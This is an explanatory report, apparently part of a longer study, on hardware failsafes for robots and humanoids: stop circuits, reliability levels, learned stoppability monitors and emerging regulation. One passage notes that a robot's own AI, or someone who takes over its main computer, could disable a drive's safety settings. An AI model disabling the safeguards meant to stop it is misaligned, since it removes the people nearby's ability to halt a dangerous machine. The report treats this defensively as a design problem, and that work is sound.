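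Both circuits lead to a safety relay, which lets power through to the arm only while both carry current. If only one circuit opens, the relay stops the arm and keeps it off until somebody finds the fault.

The relay often controls two heavy-duty switches, called contactors, wired in series on the arm's power supply. These can weld shut too, so each has a small extra contact for checking it. McMaster-Carr's *Choosing an Electrical Switch* describes relays with opposing contacts linked so that they cannot both be closed at once. If a main contact sticks closed, the checking contact stays open, and the relay will not restart the arm. In a circuit from the manual *Example Applications*, power returns only if both contactors have opened properly and somebody has released the emergency button, then pressed and released a separate start button. Releasing the emergency button alone therefore cannot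 set the machine moving.

In many newer arms, the relay acts on the drive, the electronics that feed the motor, and doesn't need to disconnect the main supply. The motor keeps turning only if the drive switches current between the motor's windings in the right order, thousands of times a second. A function called **safe torque off** blocks this switching, so the motor cannot move the joint regardless of the main program's commands.

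An arm without motor force can still coast, though, or sag under the weight of whatever it is holding. Many joints therefore have a spring-applied brake. Springs press the brake's surfaces together, and an electromagnet holds them apart while the arm is working. When the current stops, the springs clamp the joint, so a power cut applies the brake. (A robot on two legs would still have to keep its balance.)

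### Three ways of stopping

Cutting the power immediately is not always the best way to stop. An international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories:

- **Category 0** removes power from the motors at once. On arms with ABB's IRC5 controller, this happens in the drive units, according to ABB's *Protective stop and emergency stop*. The brakes then clamp the joints without coordinating them, so the arm may swing off its planned path.
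- **Category 1** uses the motors to bring the arm to a controlled halt and then removes the power. An emergency stop on a Universal Robots arm works this way. As Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* explains, the system commands all the joints to stop and cuts the power once it has confirmed that they are still.
- **Category 2** brings the arm to a controlled halt but leaves the power on. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* gives this category for the arm's safeguard stop, which a sensor can trigger when somebody steps too close. The arm can then hold its load and resume work once the person has left.

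A category 0 stop depends on the least equipment. A category 1 stop is smoother, but the drive has to keep working while it slows the arm, so designers can add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay. Automation Primer's *Emergency Stops and Guard Circuits* describes delayed relay contacts that give a motor time to halt before it loses its holding force. If the delay is half a second and the motors fail to brake, a robot hand moving at 1.5 metres per second will travel 75 centimetres before the power goes off.

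A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so a fault could set them moving again. A separate safety system therefore has to check that the arm stays where it stopped. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

These stops can also create a danger at the end of the arm. Universal Robots warns that its safety system does not cover the tool attached there. If a suction gripper needs power to hold a pane of glass, a stop that cuts its power could make it drop the glass on a worker.

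### Failsafes that nobody has to press

*Robot stopping functions*, from an ABB safety manual, treats the emergency stop as a supplement to other safeguards, not a replacement for them. Several simple devices can stop a machine even if no one notices the danger or presses a button.

A **watchdog timer** stops a machine whose program has frozen. It counts down from, say, a tenth of a second, and a working program keeps sending a signal that restarts the countdown. If the program freezes, the countdown reaches zero and the timer opens the stop circuit. But the timer detects only whether the signal arrives on time, so it won't stop a robot whose program is swinging its arm at somebody's head while still sending the signal.

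A **hold-to-run switch** lets a machine move only while a person holds it, so the machine stops if the person faints or runs away. Technicians who teach a robot arm new movements often carry a three-position version. The arm moves while they squeeze the switch halfway and stops if they let go or clench their hand, because a frightened person may do either. The switch won't stop the arm for a danger the technician hasn't noticed, and it doesn't suit a robot that has to work unattended.

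A **torque-limiting clutch** connects a motor to a joint through parts that slip when the twisting force, or torque, gets too high, so the motor can't press ever harder on somebody trapped against a wall. The force on that person is the torque divided by their distance from the joint. With a clutch set to 60 newton-metres, a robot hand 0.6 metres from the joint can push with at most 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10 kg sack. Someone trapped 0.2 metres from the joint could feel 300 newtons. The clutch slips at the same torque wherever the person is, and that torque has to be high enough for the robot's heaviest job.

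A **current limit** does a similar job electrically, because a motor's torque rises with its current. The simplest version is a fuse, but it may take seconds to blow at a moderate overload. A faster circuit can cut the current when it exceeds a fixed maximum. Lifting a heavy box may take as much current as crushing a hand, so neither device can distinguish the two. They also can't stop the first impact, because much of its force comes from the speed and weight of the moving limb.

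**Light or compliant limbs** reduce the force of an impact. Kojima and colleagues list soft materials and series elastic actuators, which put a spring between the motor and the joint, among the hardware that makes robots safer. A limb with 4 kg of moving mass travelling at 2 metres per second carries 8 joules of energy. If it hits somebody and stops within 2 millimetres, the average force is 4,000 newtons, but if padding lets it stop over 2 centimetres, the force falls to 400 newtons. A limb half as heavy would halve both forces at the same speed. But padding does not detect anything or switch off the motor, so it cannot free a trapped person, and it does not protect anyone from a knife in the robot's hand.

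These devices work well together because they deal with different dangers. Padding softens the first blow, a clutch limits the force that follows, and a watchdog cuts the power if the program freezes.

### When two safeguards fail together

Duplicating a stop circuit is only useful if both copies rarely fail at the same time. Suppose each of two circuits fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both will fail together about once in a million times.

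Now suppose that 2% of each circuit's failures have a cause that disables both. A forklift might crush the duct that carries both cables, or a technician in a hurry might bypass both circuits and forget to undo it. The chance that the pair fails is then

**0.02 × 0.001 + (0.98 × 0.001)² ≈ 21 in a million**

The shared causes account for 20 of those 21 failures, so adding a third circuit that the same causes can disable would reduce the total only to 20. Halving the share of common-cause failures to 1% would reduce the total to 11, so running the cables along different routes may achieve more than adding another cable. Engineers can also use safeguards that work on different principles, such as a clutch that still slips after somebody has bypassed both electrical circuits.

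The 2% figure is an assumption, and the true value is hard to measure because such failures are rare. Engineers usually estimate it from a checklist of precautions, such as whether the circuits are physically separate.

How often a safeguard fails when needed also depends on how quickly people find its faults. Suppose a circuit develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average. If somebody tests it once a year, a fault goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the circuit is out of action for 1/200 of the time. With monthly tests, the fraction falls to 1/2,400. Continuous monitoring reduces it further for the faults it can detect.

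### Performance levels and safety integrity levels

Engineers grade a safeguard's reliability on two standard scales. Performance levels (PL) run from a, the lowest, to e, and safety integrity levels (SIL) for machinery run from 1 to 3. Both scales limit how often a dangerous failure may occur, meaning one that leaves the safeguard unable to do its job.

| Average time between dangerous failures, at least | Performance level | Safety integrity level |
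|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | a | none |
| 100,000 hours | b | 1 |
| 330,000 hours | c | 1 |
| 1 million hours | d | 2 |
| 10 million hours | e | 3 |

The two-contactor emergency-stop circuit in *Example Applications* reaches PL e and SIL 3. Universal Robots builds its arms' safety functions to PL d and, according to its glossary, designs them so that no single fault can disable one.

If 1,000 arms ran nonstop and each had one safety function that only just met PL d, one of those functions would fail dangerously about every six weeks. The failure could hurt someone only if the safeguard was needed before the fault was found.

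Engineers arrive at these levels mostly by calculation, combining the failure rates of the parts with the layout of the circuits and the share of faults that monitoring can detect. The result doesn't account for flawed requirements. A clutch can be highly reliable and still fail to protect people if its designers set it to slip at a force that breaks ribs.

### A reactor's backup without computers

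British nuclear regulators faced the problem of common-cause failures when they assessed the EPR, a reactor that the French companies EDF and AREVA wanted to build in Britain. Two computer systems were meant to protect the reactor in an accident. The companies claimed that one, Teleperm XS, would fail once in 100,000 demands and the other, SPPA-T2000, once in 10,000. The combined claim was therefore one failure in a billion demands.

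The Health and Safety Executive's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* found several reasons to doubt the reliability claimed for two computer-based systems. Nuclear guidance normally accepted no claim better than one failure in 10,000 demands for such a system, but one claim went beyond that limit and the other was at it. The same company had originally developed both systems, and they were highly interconnected. Less important systems could also send signals to more important ones.

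The regulators compared the EPR design with Sizewell B, an existing British reactor that combines a computer-based protection system with a hardware-based one. For the most frequent faults, the claim for Sizewell B's two systems together was one failure in 10 million. The EPR's designers claimed a failure rate 100 times lower with two computer systems. As far as the regulators knew, one of those systems had not been developed to the nuclear standards for protection systems.

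A claim of one failure in a billion is also practically impossible to test. EDF and AREVA later planned 46,500 statistical tests of Teleperm XS in one configuration. If the tests are realistic and the system passes them all, the results will support a claim of one failure in 10,000 with 99% confidence. The same method would need about 4.6 billion tests to support a claim of one in a billion.

The French and Finnish regulators had similar concerns. In November 2009 they and the British regulators issued the *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor*, published by the French regulator ASN. They concluded that the original design did not keep the safety systems independent of the systems that run the reactor in normal operation. AREVA replied that nobody had questioned the reactor's actual safety, World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems* reported. The British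 regulators had not found a fault that would cause an accident, but they could not license a reactor on a reliability figure that nobody could justify.

The British regulators suggested a hardware backup, which the Finnish version of the reactor already had. EDF and AREVA agreed to add one and to claim lower reliability for the computers.

| | Original claim: one failure in | Revised claim: one failure in |
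|---|---|---|
| Teleperm XS | 100,000 demands | 10,000 demands |
| SPPA-T2000 | 10,000 demands | 100 demands |
| Non-computerised backup | none | 1,000 demands |
| All together, if independent | 1 billion demands | 1 billion demands |

The product of the revised claims is the same as before, but each claim is now much easier to justify. The backup should also survive a software error that disables both computer systems.

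The backup has four separate sets of equipment, and it acts automatically when at least two of them signal that action is needed. Operators have manual controls wired directly to the electrical switches for the pumps and valves. The companies also agreed that signals would normally travel only outwards from the main protection system, so that a fault in a less important system could not interfere with it.

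Adding the backup did not remove every shared weakness. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013), by the body that had taken over the work, describes several that came to light as the design developed:

- The two computer systems contained some of the same hardware and software components, although they were supposed to be different. The companies agreed to replace or avoid those components.
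- The companies planned to let the backup share sensors with one of the computer systems. The regulator required detailed calculations to show that this was acceptable before builders poured the concrete for the reactor's main buildings.
- For some functions, two of the four sets of equipment used one type of signal-processing module and two used another. A fault in one type could disable two sets while a third was off for maintenance. That would leave only one, and the system needs two to act. The companies rearranged the modules.

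The regulator was satisfied with the overall design in 2013 but left much of the detailed proof for later. A reactor is an easier case than a robot in one respect, because engineers know its safe state (shut down and cooled) and fairly simple electronics can bring it about.

### What counts as hardware?

EDF and AREVA's backup, the Non-Computerised Safety System, has computerised parts that display alarms and record data, but the shutdown does not rely on them. Many ordinary safety relays and motor drives, however, use firmware, which is software stored inside a device, to determine when to stop the machine.

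A relay with firmware can still be a hardware failsafe as this report defines it, because it may work without the robot's control software. But the firmware can have bugs, and somebody may be able to change it, so who can change the device, and how, matters more than whether it is called hardware.

Changing the force at which a mechanical clutch slips normally requires someone to go to the robot with a tool. Changing how a relay with permanent firmware behaves requires someone to replace the relay or its chip. But a technician may be able to change a drive's safety settings with a laptop and a password. If the robot's main computer can update the drive, the robot's own AI or anyone who takes over that computer may be able to disable the safeguard. The Triton attackers took a similar route, reaching a plant's safety controllers through its network.

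Adjustable settings are often useful because a factory may want an arm to move quickly behind a fence and slowly beside people. Universal Robots lets customers configure, deactivate or mute some safety functions, but not the arm's fundamental protections. Buyers should find out whether someone has to be at the machine to change these settings or can change them remotely.

It may be harder to keep the safeguard separate in a humanoid. A factory arm's drives can sit in a cabinet outside the robot, but a humanoid may have more than 30 joints and has to carry all their electronics. In *AI can’t outrun a humanoid’s hardware*, Friedrich (2026) argues for designing fault detection and safe states into the joints from the start. He is an executive at a chip company that could profit from this, but space inside a humanoid is limited. If all the joints use the same chip and firmware, one bug could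 disable safe torque off in every joint, and in every other robot of that model.

Researchers have paid less attention to who could tamper with such devices. Of the 121 studies reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), most focused on physical safety and fewer on cybersecurity.

One precaution is to put a switch inside the robot's casing that physically disconnects the circuit used to rewrite the firmware. Unlike the key in the Triton attack, this switch works without software reading its position. While the circuit is disconnected, no program could rewrite the firmware, and a technician would have to open the casing and close the switch to install an update.

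## Why can a walking robot not simply be switched off?

When a factory arm loses power, brakes lock its joints, and it stays roughly where it was because its base is bolted to the floor. A two-legged robot carries its weight high above two small feet, so its motors have to keep correcting its balance. If it loses power while walking, it falls. Brakes on its joints wouldn't help much, because a robot that locks up mid-step still topples.

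Cutting a walking robot's power can make it fall and injure the person who pressed the button. If a robot 1.7 metres tall tips over stiffly from a lean of five degrees, its head hits the ground about 1.2 seconds later at about 7 metres per second. A robot whose joints went limp would crumple and probably land less hard, but anyone who has just pressed a button on its body is close enough for it to land on them. If you cut the power to a humanoid, "it can fall over and crush you," the safety engineer Michele Silva said in the story that Mint republished.

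This is a problem for the argument's sixth premise, that triggering the failsafe leaves people nearby safer than letting the robot carry on.

### A safe state that needs power

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that the rules for industrial machines assume a machine is safe once its power is off, and that it then stays safe without energy or computation. A humanoid needs both just to stand still. Engineers at Siemens call this problem the fail-passive gap.

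To find out where the existing rules stop working, they built an ordinary factory safety system around a G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. The robot moved small cubes along a conveyor in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. If somebody pressed the emergency stop or walked through a row of light beams on the open side, a safety computer sent the robot a stop signal by radio.

Engineers can calculate the reliability of everything up to that signal. In a comparable Siemens circuit for ordinary machines, they can also calculate the reliability of the last step, because two contactors cut the power. The pair should fail dangerously about once in 690 million hours. In the humanoid, the robot's own balancing program carries out the last step. It runs on a computer that was not designed for safety functions, and its failure rate is unknown.

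A robot with one foot in the air has to put that foot down before it can stop, so the G1 took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to halt. Signal delays brought the worst case to about 1.1 seconds. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers nearly 1.8 metres, which is more than the shorter side of the robot's workspace.

Ding and colleagues also broke the radio connection in four different ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. This is encouraging, but a robot that fell in one stop out of ten would still have a 28% chance of passing all twelve trials.

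### Would the robot survive the stop?

An emergency stop for a humanoid therefore has to start a **fallback controller**, a separate, fixed program that takes over and brings the robot to a **minimum-risk condition**, the resting state in which the robot does the least harm. But the controller can't reach that state from every position.

In March 2026 a team from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens published a way to predict when it can. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define the safe-stoppability of a state, meaning the robot's position and movement at one instant, as

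**the probability that the fallback controller, triggered in that state, reaches the minimum-risk condition within a time limit, without a fall or a forbidden collision on the way**

Forcing a joint past its limit also counts as a failure. A state is stoppable if this probability is above a chosen threshold. Whether a state is stoppable depends on the fallback controller as well as the robot, so a better controller makes more states stoppable.

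The researchers tested the idea on a G1 with 29 joints. It picked up an object from a cart on a conveyor, carried it to another area and put it down. The minimum-risk condition was standing upright with both feet on the ground and the arms in a set position. The fallback controller could bring the robot into this pose from many positions, but it had no information about the conveyor or anything else nearby.

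Testing on a real robot which stops fail would mean dropping it thousands of times, so the researchers used simulation. They recorded the robot's states during its work, started a simulated robot in those states, triggered the fallback controller and noted what happened. The robot could not be stopped safely from 30.5% of the 8,428 states in the default simulated test set.

In most of these failures, the robot's feet stayed still while its upper body hit something on the way to the resting pose. The danger was greatest when it was picking up or putting down the object. So the figure of almost a third largely reflects how badly one resting pose suited one workplace, rather than how often an emergency stop would make the robot fall over. A fallback controller that pulled the arms in before straightening up might do much better, and the researchers suggest using the failures to improve the controller.

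They then trained a neural network, which they call a monitor, to predict from the robot's current state whether a stop would succeed. The monitor could start the stop before the robot entered a state from which stopping no longer worked. To run fewer simulations, they collected more examples from situations in which earlier versions of the monitor had been wrong. Trained on 7,339 examples, the monitor detected 87.9% of unsafe states, compared with 78.3% when it was trained on 7,212 examples spread evenly over the robot's movements.

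The monitor still worked well after changes to the simulated joints and motors, but not on a grippier floor. The robot's feet no longer slid slightly as it braked, so it tended to tip over their edges. The share of unsafe states rose to 36.8%, and the monitor detected only 74.7% of them, compared with 88.8% on the normal floor. A factory that laid new rubber matting might therefore have to retest its monitor.

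On five new runs of the physical robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of unsafe states and 70.0% of safe ones. The states were labelled safe or unsafe using simulated stops, so the result shows only that the monitor usually matches the simulator. How often the simulator correctly predicts the outcome of a real stop remains unknown from these runs.

### The price of caution

The researchers could make the monitor more cautious by changing its threshold. They measured the effect on a simulated test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe states. The last two columns below convert their percentages into errors.

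| Threshold | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised | Misses per 1,000 unsafe states | False alarms per 1,000 safe states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 99.38% | 62.05% | 6 | 380 |
| 0.53 | 94.05% | 93.58% | 60 | 64 |
| 0.57 | 81.52% | 98.86% | 185 | 11 |

At the most cautious setting, a robot that stopped at every alarm would stop in more than a third of harmless states. A monitor that kept the robot out of every unsafe state might also prevent it from doing its job, because it often has to pass through such states to pick anything up. This is another reason to improve the fallback controller first.

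Sun, Pan and colleagues claim that recognising more than 99% of unsafe states "fundamentally satisfies" the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2, the middle safety integrity level for machinery. They may be thinking of the version of the scale for safeguards that rarely have to act, where SIL 2 means failing less than once in every 100 times they are needed. For machinery, SIL 2 requires at least a million hours between dangerous failures, and accuracy on a set of sampled states doesn't measure the time between failures.

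Suppose somebody stops the robot once every ten hours, at a random moment. If 30.5% of moments are unsafe and the most cautious monitor misses 0.62% of those, the average time between stops that fail without a warning is

**10 ÷ (0.305 × 0.0062) ≈ 5,300 hours**

That would be nearly 200 times as often as SIL 2 allows. With one stop a year, a monitor of the same accuracy would do far better. Even then, the calculation would cover only the network's mistakes, and certification also has to deal with broken sensors, crashed computers and design errors.

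Three of the four engineers who wrote the fail-passive paper had also worked on the March paper, and by August they were more careful. Ding and colleagues write that a learned monitor can reduce the risk but doesn't by itself provide a failure rate that an assessor could certify, which seems the better reading of the evidence.

### Choosing when to fall

If the robot can't stop upright, it may be best for it to fall gently. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the G1 that stops the robot upright unless it predicts that this will fail. In that case, it switches the motors to damping, which makes them resist movement, so the robot falls more slowly than it would with no power.

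The program for stopping upright worked in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated trials, which started from poses and speeds recorded from people. It succeeded more than 94% of the time below 2 metres per second, but did much worse somewhere between 2 and 3 metres per second. That is a jogging pace, and humanoids can already run much faster.

The robot tries to stop upright only if two neural networks both predict success in five readings in a row, which takes about a tenth of a second. The networks run all the time, so these readings already exist when somebody presses the button, and the check causes no delay. In another simulated test, the system wrongly approved 31 of the 797 attempts to stop upright that would have failed. It also rejected 1,491 of the 15,364 attempts that would have worked, so the robot would sometimes go down unnecessarily.

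Long and colleagues then stopped a real G1 150 times, 30 times in each of five movements, near the moments that looked riskiest. The robot failed in six of the 120 stops from the four easier movements and in 28 of the 30 from the hardest one. However, they had not recorded the robot's pose, so they inferred the failures from the output of the same networks they were testing. An independent count of the falls would have made these results much stronger.

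All three studies used a robot about 1.3 metres tall that weighs about 35 kilograms. For the reasons Brooks gives, a full-size humanoid would be more dangerous if the stop went wrong.

### The stop needs software

The fifth and sixth premises conflict when the robot walks. A switch that cuts the power works independently of the robot's software, but the robot may then fall on somebody. A controlled stop prevents the fall only if the sensors, the computer and the fallback controller all work. A failsafe with no software in it therefore suits a factory arm much better than a humanoid.

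Driverless cars have a similar problem, because a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash. Their minimum-risk condition is often to be parked at the roadside, and getting there takes working software. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then did what was usually safest and pulled over, dragging her about six metres.

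The software that stops the robot can be separate from the AI that normally controls it, though. A stop button could work a relay that disconnects the AI's computer from the motors and connects a small computer that runs only the fallback controller. The AI then couldn't prevent the stop unless it could rewrite the small computer's program. The two computers would still share the motors and the battery, and possibly the balance sensors, so one fault could stop both from controlling the robot.

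A fall sometimes does less harm than leaving the robot running. If a robot is hitting somebody and its fallback controller doesn't respond, cutting the power is probably right even if the robot then falls on them. So there is still a good case for a hardware cut-off as a last resort.

### Stop, kneel, then cut the power

A delayed power cut, like the one on some factory arms, can combine a fallback controller with a hardware timer. The stop button starts both at once. A factory arm can lose power as soon as it is still, but a humanoid has to kneel, sit or lie down first.

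Suppose a robot needs one second to stop walking and three seconds to kneel. A timer that cuts the power after five seconds leaves one second to spare. If the fallback controller works, the robot is on its knees by then, but if the controller fails, the robot could walk 7.5 metres at 1.5 metres per second or hit somebody several times before the power goes off. A two-second timer would limit that danger, but it would cut the power while a robot with a working controller was still kneeling down.

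One safeguard at Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, created a new danger. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, it added a safety controller outside its Digit robot, and the robot could fall if the two lost contact. Agility later put a dedicated safety computer on board and gave Digit a category 1 stop, so that the robot would come to a controlled halt if the connection failed or somebody triggered a stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the computer's safety functions meet performance level d, the second-highest level.

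Digit also crouches when it detects a possible safety problem and lies curled up when it powers off, according to FutureParty's *Humanoid Robots Get Kill Switches*. The company still kept the barriers because it didn't consider these measures enough to let people work beside the robot.

Its new model, Digit 5, is supposed to work without them. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that it can move aside, stand still or drop to its knees when a person approaches. Kneeling early is a sensible answer to the problem of time, because the robot is already low and stable if somebody then has to cut its power. But it relies on AI and a software-based safety control to detect the person first, according to *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026).

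It is too early to say how well this works. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, described the robot's Nvidia computer as part of a safety case that the company was still building. According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, which reported his remarks, the first customers should get the robot in the first half of 2027.

The German company Neura wants its 80 kg robot to take up less space when it falls. Its founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot will try to recover its balance and, if it can't, will collapse onto itself like an imploding building. That should protect somebody standing two metres away, but perhaps not somebody whose foot is underneath. Reger didn't say how often the collapse goes as planned.

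### Fewer legs, less weight

A maker can also avoid most of the problem by building a robot that stays up without power. Dexmate, a company near San Francisco, puts long arms on a wheeled base that contains the battery and electronics. The weight in the base keeps the robot upright, and co-founder Yuzhe Qin told the Wall Street Journal that "it will not fall." A hardware cut-off then works much as it does on a factory arm, as long as brakes hold the wheels on a slope. However, wheels handle stairs and rough ground poorly, and a robot that balances on only two wheels still falls when its power goes off.

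Brooks's point about scale is also an argument for smaller walking robots, because an exact half-size copy hits the ground with a sixteenth of the energy when it falls. But a robot that small can't reach a high shelf or lift a patient, and customers want humanoids for that kind of work.

Digit 5 can repeatedly lift about 23 kilograms, up from about 16 for the previous model. InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026) gives the robot's weight as 128.8 kilograms. If that is correct, Digit 5 is much heavier than Neura's robot, and a failure to kneel in time would have worse consequences.

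### How strict should the rules be?

Roboticists disagree about how strict the safety standards for humanoids should be, The Information reported. Much of the discussion takes place in the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), an American trade group. According to FutureParty's summary of the report, one side wants to put safety above everything else, while the other fears that heavy rules will stifle innovation. They also disagree about whether a stop button within everyone's reach is the safest choice. If the button just cuts the power, a passer-by who presses it could make the robot fall on a worker.

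Both sides have a reasonable worry. Ding and colleagues' analysis suggests that no walking robot could yet meet rules that required a certified failure rate for the whole stop. But if the rules accepted any controlled stop, workers might trust their lives to a program whose failure rate nobody knows.

Agility Robotics helps lead the work on the new standards and criticises makers whose robots bump into people in demonstrations. It has more experience of factory work than most of its rivals, with over 65,000 hours of operation, but it also has a commercial interest in rules that its rivals would find harder to meet.

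The main international standard will be ISO 25785-1, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which could become unstable without power. These include robots with two or four legs and those that balance on wheels. ISO members approved the project in May 2025. A3's Carole Franklin said in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and hope to publish it around May 2028.

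ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists the standard as a committee draft on which consultation has begun. In September 2026 it was still under committee review, according to TecnoAndroid, and 89 member countries have yet to vote on it. ISO standards are voluntary, but Franklin expects customers and regulators to demand certification.

Even when finished, the standard will apply only in workplaces that the public can't freely enter. For household robots, ISO refers makers to other standards, such as ISO 13482 for service robots. The new standard therefore won't cover a humanoid that helps an old man out of bed at home, although he may be less able than a factory worker to get out of the way if it falls.

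## Who has proposed or required hardware failsafes, and what exactly do they ask for?

The standard for balancing robots is still a draft, but makers of ordinary machines have had to fit emergency stops for decades. The European Union made this a legal requirement in 1989, and the current version is the closest the law comes to requiring hardware failsafes in robots. Lawmakers who write rules for AI models mostly want developers to be able to shut a model down, but don't specify how.

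### Emergency stops in machine law

The EU's current rules are in the Machinery Directive of 2006, which the Machinery Regulation of 2023 is due to replace on January 20, 2027. Under both, the manufacturer must fit nearly every machine with at least one emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly. The stop must work in every operating mode. After someone presses it, the machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately releases the stop, and releasing it must not restart the machine. Hand-held tools are exempt, and so are machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

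The stop must also end the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". An emergency stop that makes an 80 kg humanoid fall on the person who pressed the button would seem to violate this requirement. But the law allows an emergency stop to trigger protective movements where necessary, so one that makes the robot kneel before cutting its power might comply.

The law requires a physical control, but the circuits behind it may contain software if they are reliable enough. The new regulation adds that a machine that learns must not change its own safety settings in ways that could be dangerous, and that its control system must withstand foreseeable attacks. If a maker relies on certain kinds of machine learning for a safety function, an independent body must assess the product before it goes on sale. This rule might cover a network that predicts whether a humanoid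 can stop without falling.

Many household appliances come under other EU laws instead of the machinery rules. It isn't obvious which would apply to a humanoid that folds laundry.

The ISO 10218 standard sets detailed safety requirements for industrial robots. The 2025 edition has one part for companies that make robots and another for companies that install them. It requires an emergency stop that overrides the robot's other controls, and it covers cybersecurity where a breach could make the robot dangerous. ISO standards are voluntary, but European law presumes that a manufacturer has met its legal duties if it follows a standard that the EU has officially recognised for those duties. The United States has no federal regulation specifically for industrial robots, but its workplace safety agency can penalise employers who ignore a recognised hazard.

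The previous edition of ISO 10218 dated from 2011, when few people expected humanoids in factories. Sárosi found more generally that the main safety standards lag behind advances in humanoid technology.

### China's switch for emotions

In 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed that humanoids should have a one-click way to turn off their "emotional mode", meaning any emotional responses that they simulate. This is the "kill switch" in the title of Head Topics' *China Proposes Emotional Kill Switch for Humanoid Robots*, and it would not stop the robot itself. According to the article, China accounts for more than 90% of the world market for humanoids, so a Chinese rule about stopping them would affect most of them.

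If a companion robot were hugging an old woman too tightly and she used this switch, the robot might stop saying affectionate things, but its arms could keep squeezing. She would need an emergency stop or some other control over its movements to make it let go.

The ministry is concerned that people will become emotionally dependent on robots. Its proposal would also require a robot to get explicit consent before intimate physical contact and to remind people that it is a machine. None of the measures listed in the Head Topics article would physically stop a robot. The measures were still open to public comment, although parts of the article describe them as already mandatory. Chinese factory arms are better covered, because China has a national safety standard for industrial robots based on an earlier edition of ISO 10218.

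The American government has also acted on humanoids without addressing how to stop them. In late July 2026 the Trump administration announced restrictions on new Chinese-made humanoids and four-legged robots, citing national security, cybersecurity and supply chains, according to *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026), a republished Newsweek story.

### RAND's list

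Vermeer and colleagues, who described the attack on the Californian ports, have drawn up nine example policies for mobile robots, including driverless cars and drones. Manufacturers don't have to follow these policies unless policymakers turn them into rules, which they say would need careful attention to trade-offs.

It doesn't sort the policies into hardware and software, but most of them depend at least partly on software:

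- **Limits on speed, range of motion and torque.** These would apply to some uses. A gardening robot might have a low top speed, for example, and a robot that cares for old people might have a weak grip so that it can't pinch them. A limit is physical if the maker fits a motor too weak to exceed it, and software-based if a program holds back a stronger motor.
- **Updates only by wire.** A robot could receive new software only at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. This is a physical safeguard if no radio in the robot can reach the memory that stores its software. If a program merely rejects wireless updates, an attacker who controls that program can accept them.
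- **Wireless safe-shutdown receivers.** A malfunctioning robot would choose where to stop by a fixed order of priorities: first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and then go to a safe place to wait for repair. The receiver is hardware, but the robot needs working software to do any of this.
- **Controlled wireless access.** Three policies fall under this heading. The robot would ignore wireless signals except from authorised sources, authorised people could steer it away from danger over an encrypted link, and special transmitters could warn it away from places such as oil refineries.
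- **Status beacons.** A robot would announce its location and condition to people and machines nearby.
- **Bans on artificial general intelligence in control systems.** Two policies would keep it out of the programs that control robots and stop it from building or downloading such programs without human authorisation. A narrower AI, specialised for navigation and the robot's task, would control the robot instead.

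The nine policies do not include an emergency stop button or a switch that cuts power to the motors. Leaving these out makes some sense for drones, which would fall out of the sky if their motors lost power, and for attacks on thousands of robots at once. But it means that one of the most detailed proposals for controlling dangerous robots would not by itself give bystanders a way to stop a robot near them.

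The wired-update rule is one of the more promising ideas because it would prevent a stranger from taking over a robot by sending it new software while it works. It would not stop an attacker who had broken into the manufacturer's own systems, since the malicious update would arrive through the authorised charging station, but it could slow the attack down. If robots charge once every eight hours at different times, an eighth of them on average will receive the update in the first hour, and somebody may notice the problem before the update reaches the rest.

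The strongest hardware measure in the paper, though not on its list, is the principle that a robot should have only the parts its job requires and that regulators should ask its maker to justify anything more. A robot that never has to pick things up would have no hands, and one that does simple work would lack the computing power to run a large AI model. Without an arm, a hacked vacuum cleaner could not stab anyone. The principle works less well for humanoids, which companies sell as machines that can do almost any job.

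Vermeer and colleagues think that few restrictions, if any, would limit robots' capabilities in every setting without some economic cost. They also warn that makers might satisfy the wording of a ban while getting round its purpose, and that inspectors would struggle to check so many machines.

### What robot companies have promised

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, suggested a different safeguard for Optimus, the company's humanoid robot. Musk (2022) discussed the robot with Chris Anderson, the head of TED, in *A future worth getting excited about*, an interview recorded that April. Teslarati quotes Musk as wanting "a localized rom chip on the robot that cannot be updated over the air". The robot would stop if somebody said "stop stop stop".

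ROM stands for read-only memory, which a device can read but not normally rewrite. An attacker who took over Tesla's update system could change the rest of the robot's software, but not the program on this chip. That protection would be valuable if a bad update reached every Optimus on the same day.

But a chip that reacts to a spoken word still has to run software to pick the word out of background noise. If that software misheard people with a certain accent, Tesla couldn't fix it remotely and might have to replace the chip in every robot. The chip would count as a hardware failsafe only if it could stop the motors without going through the main computer.

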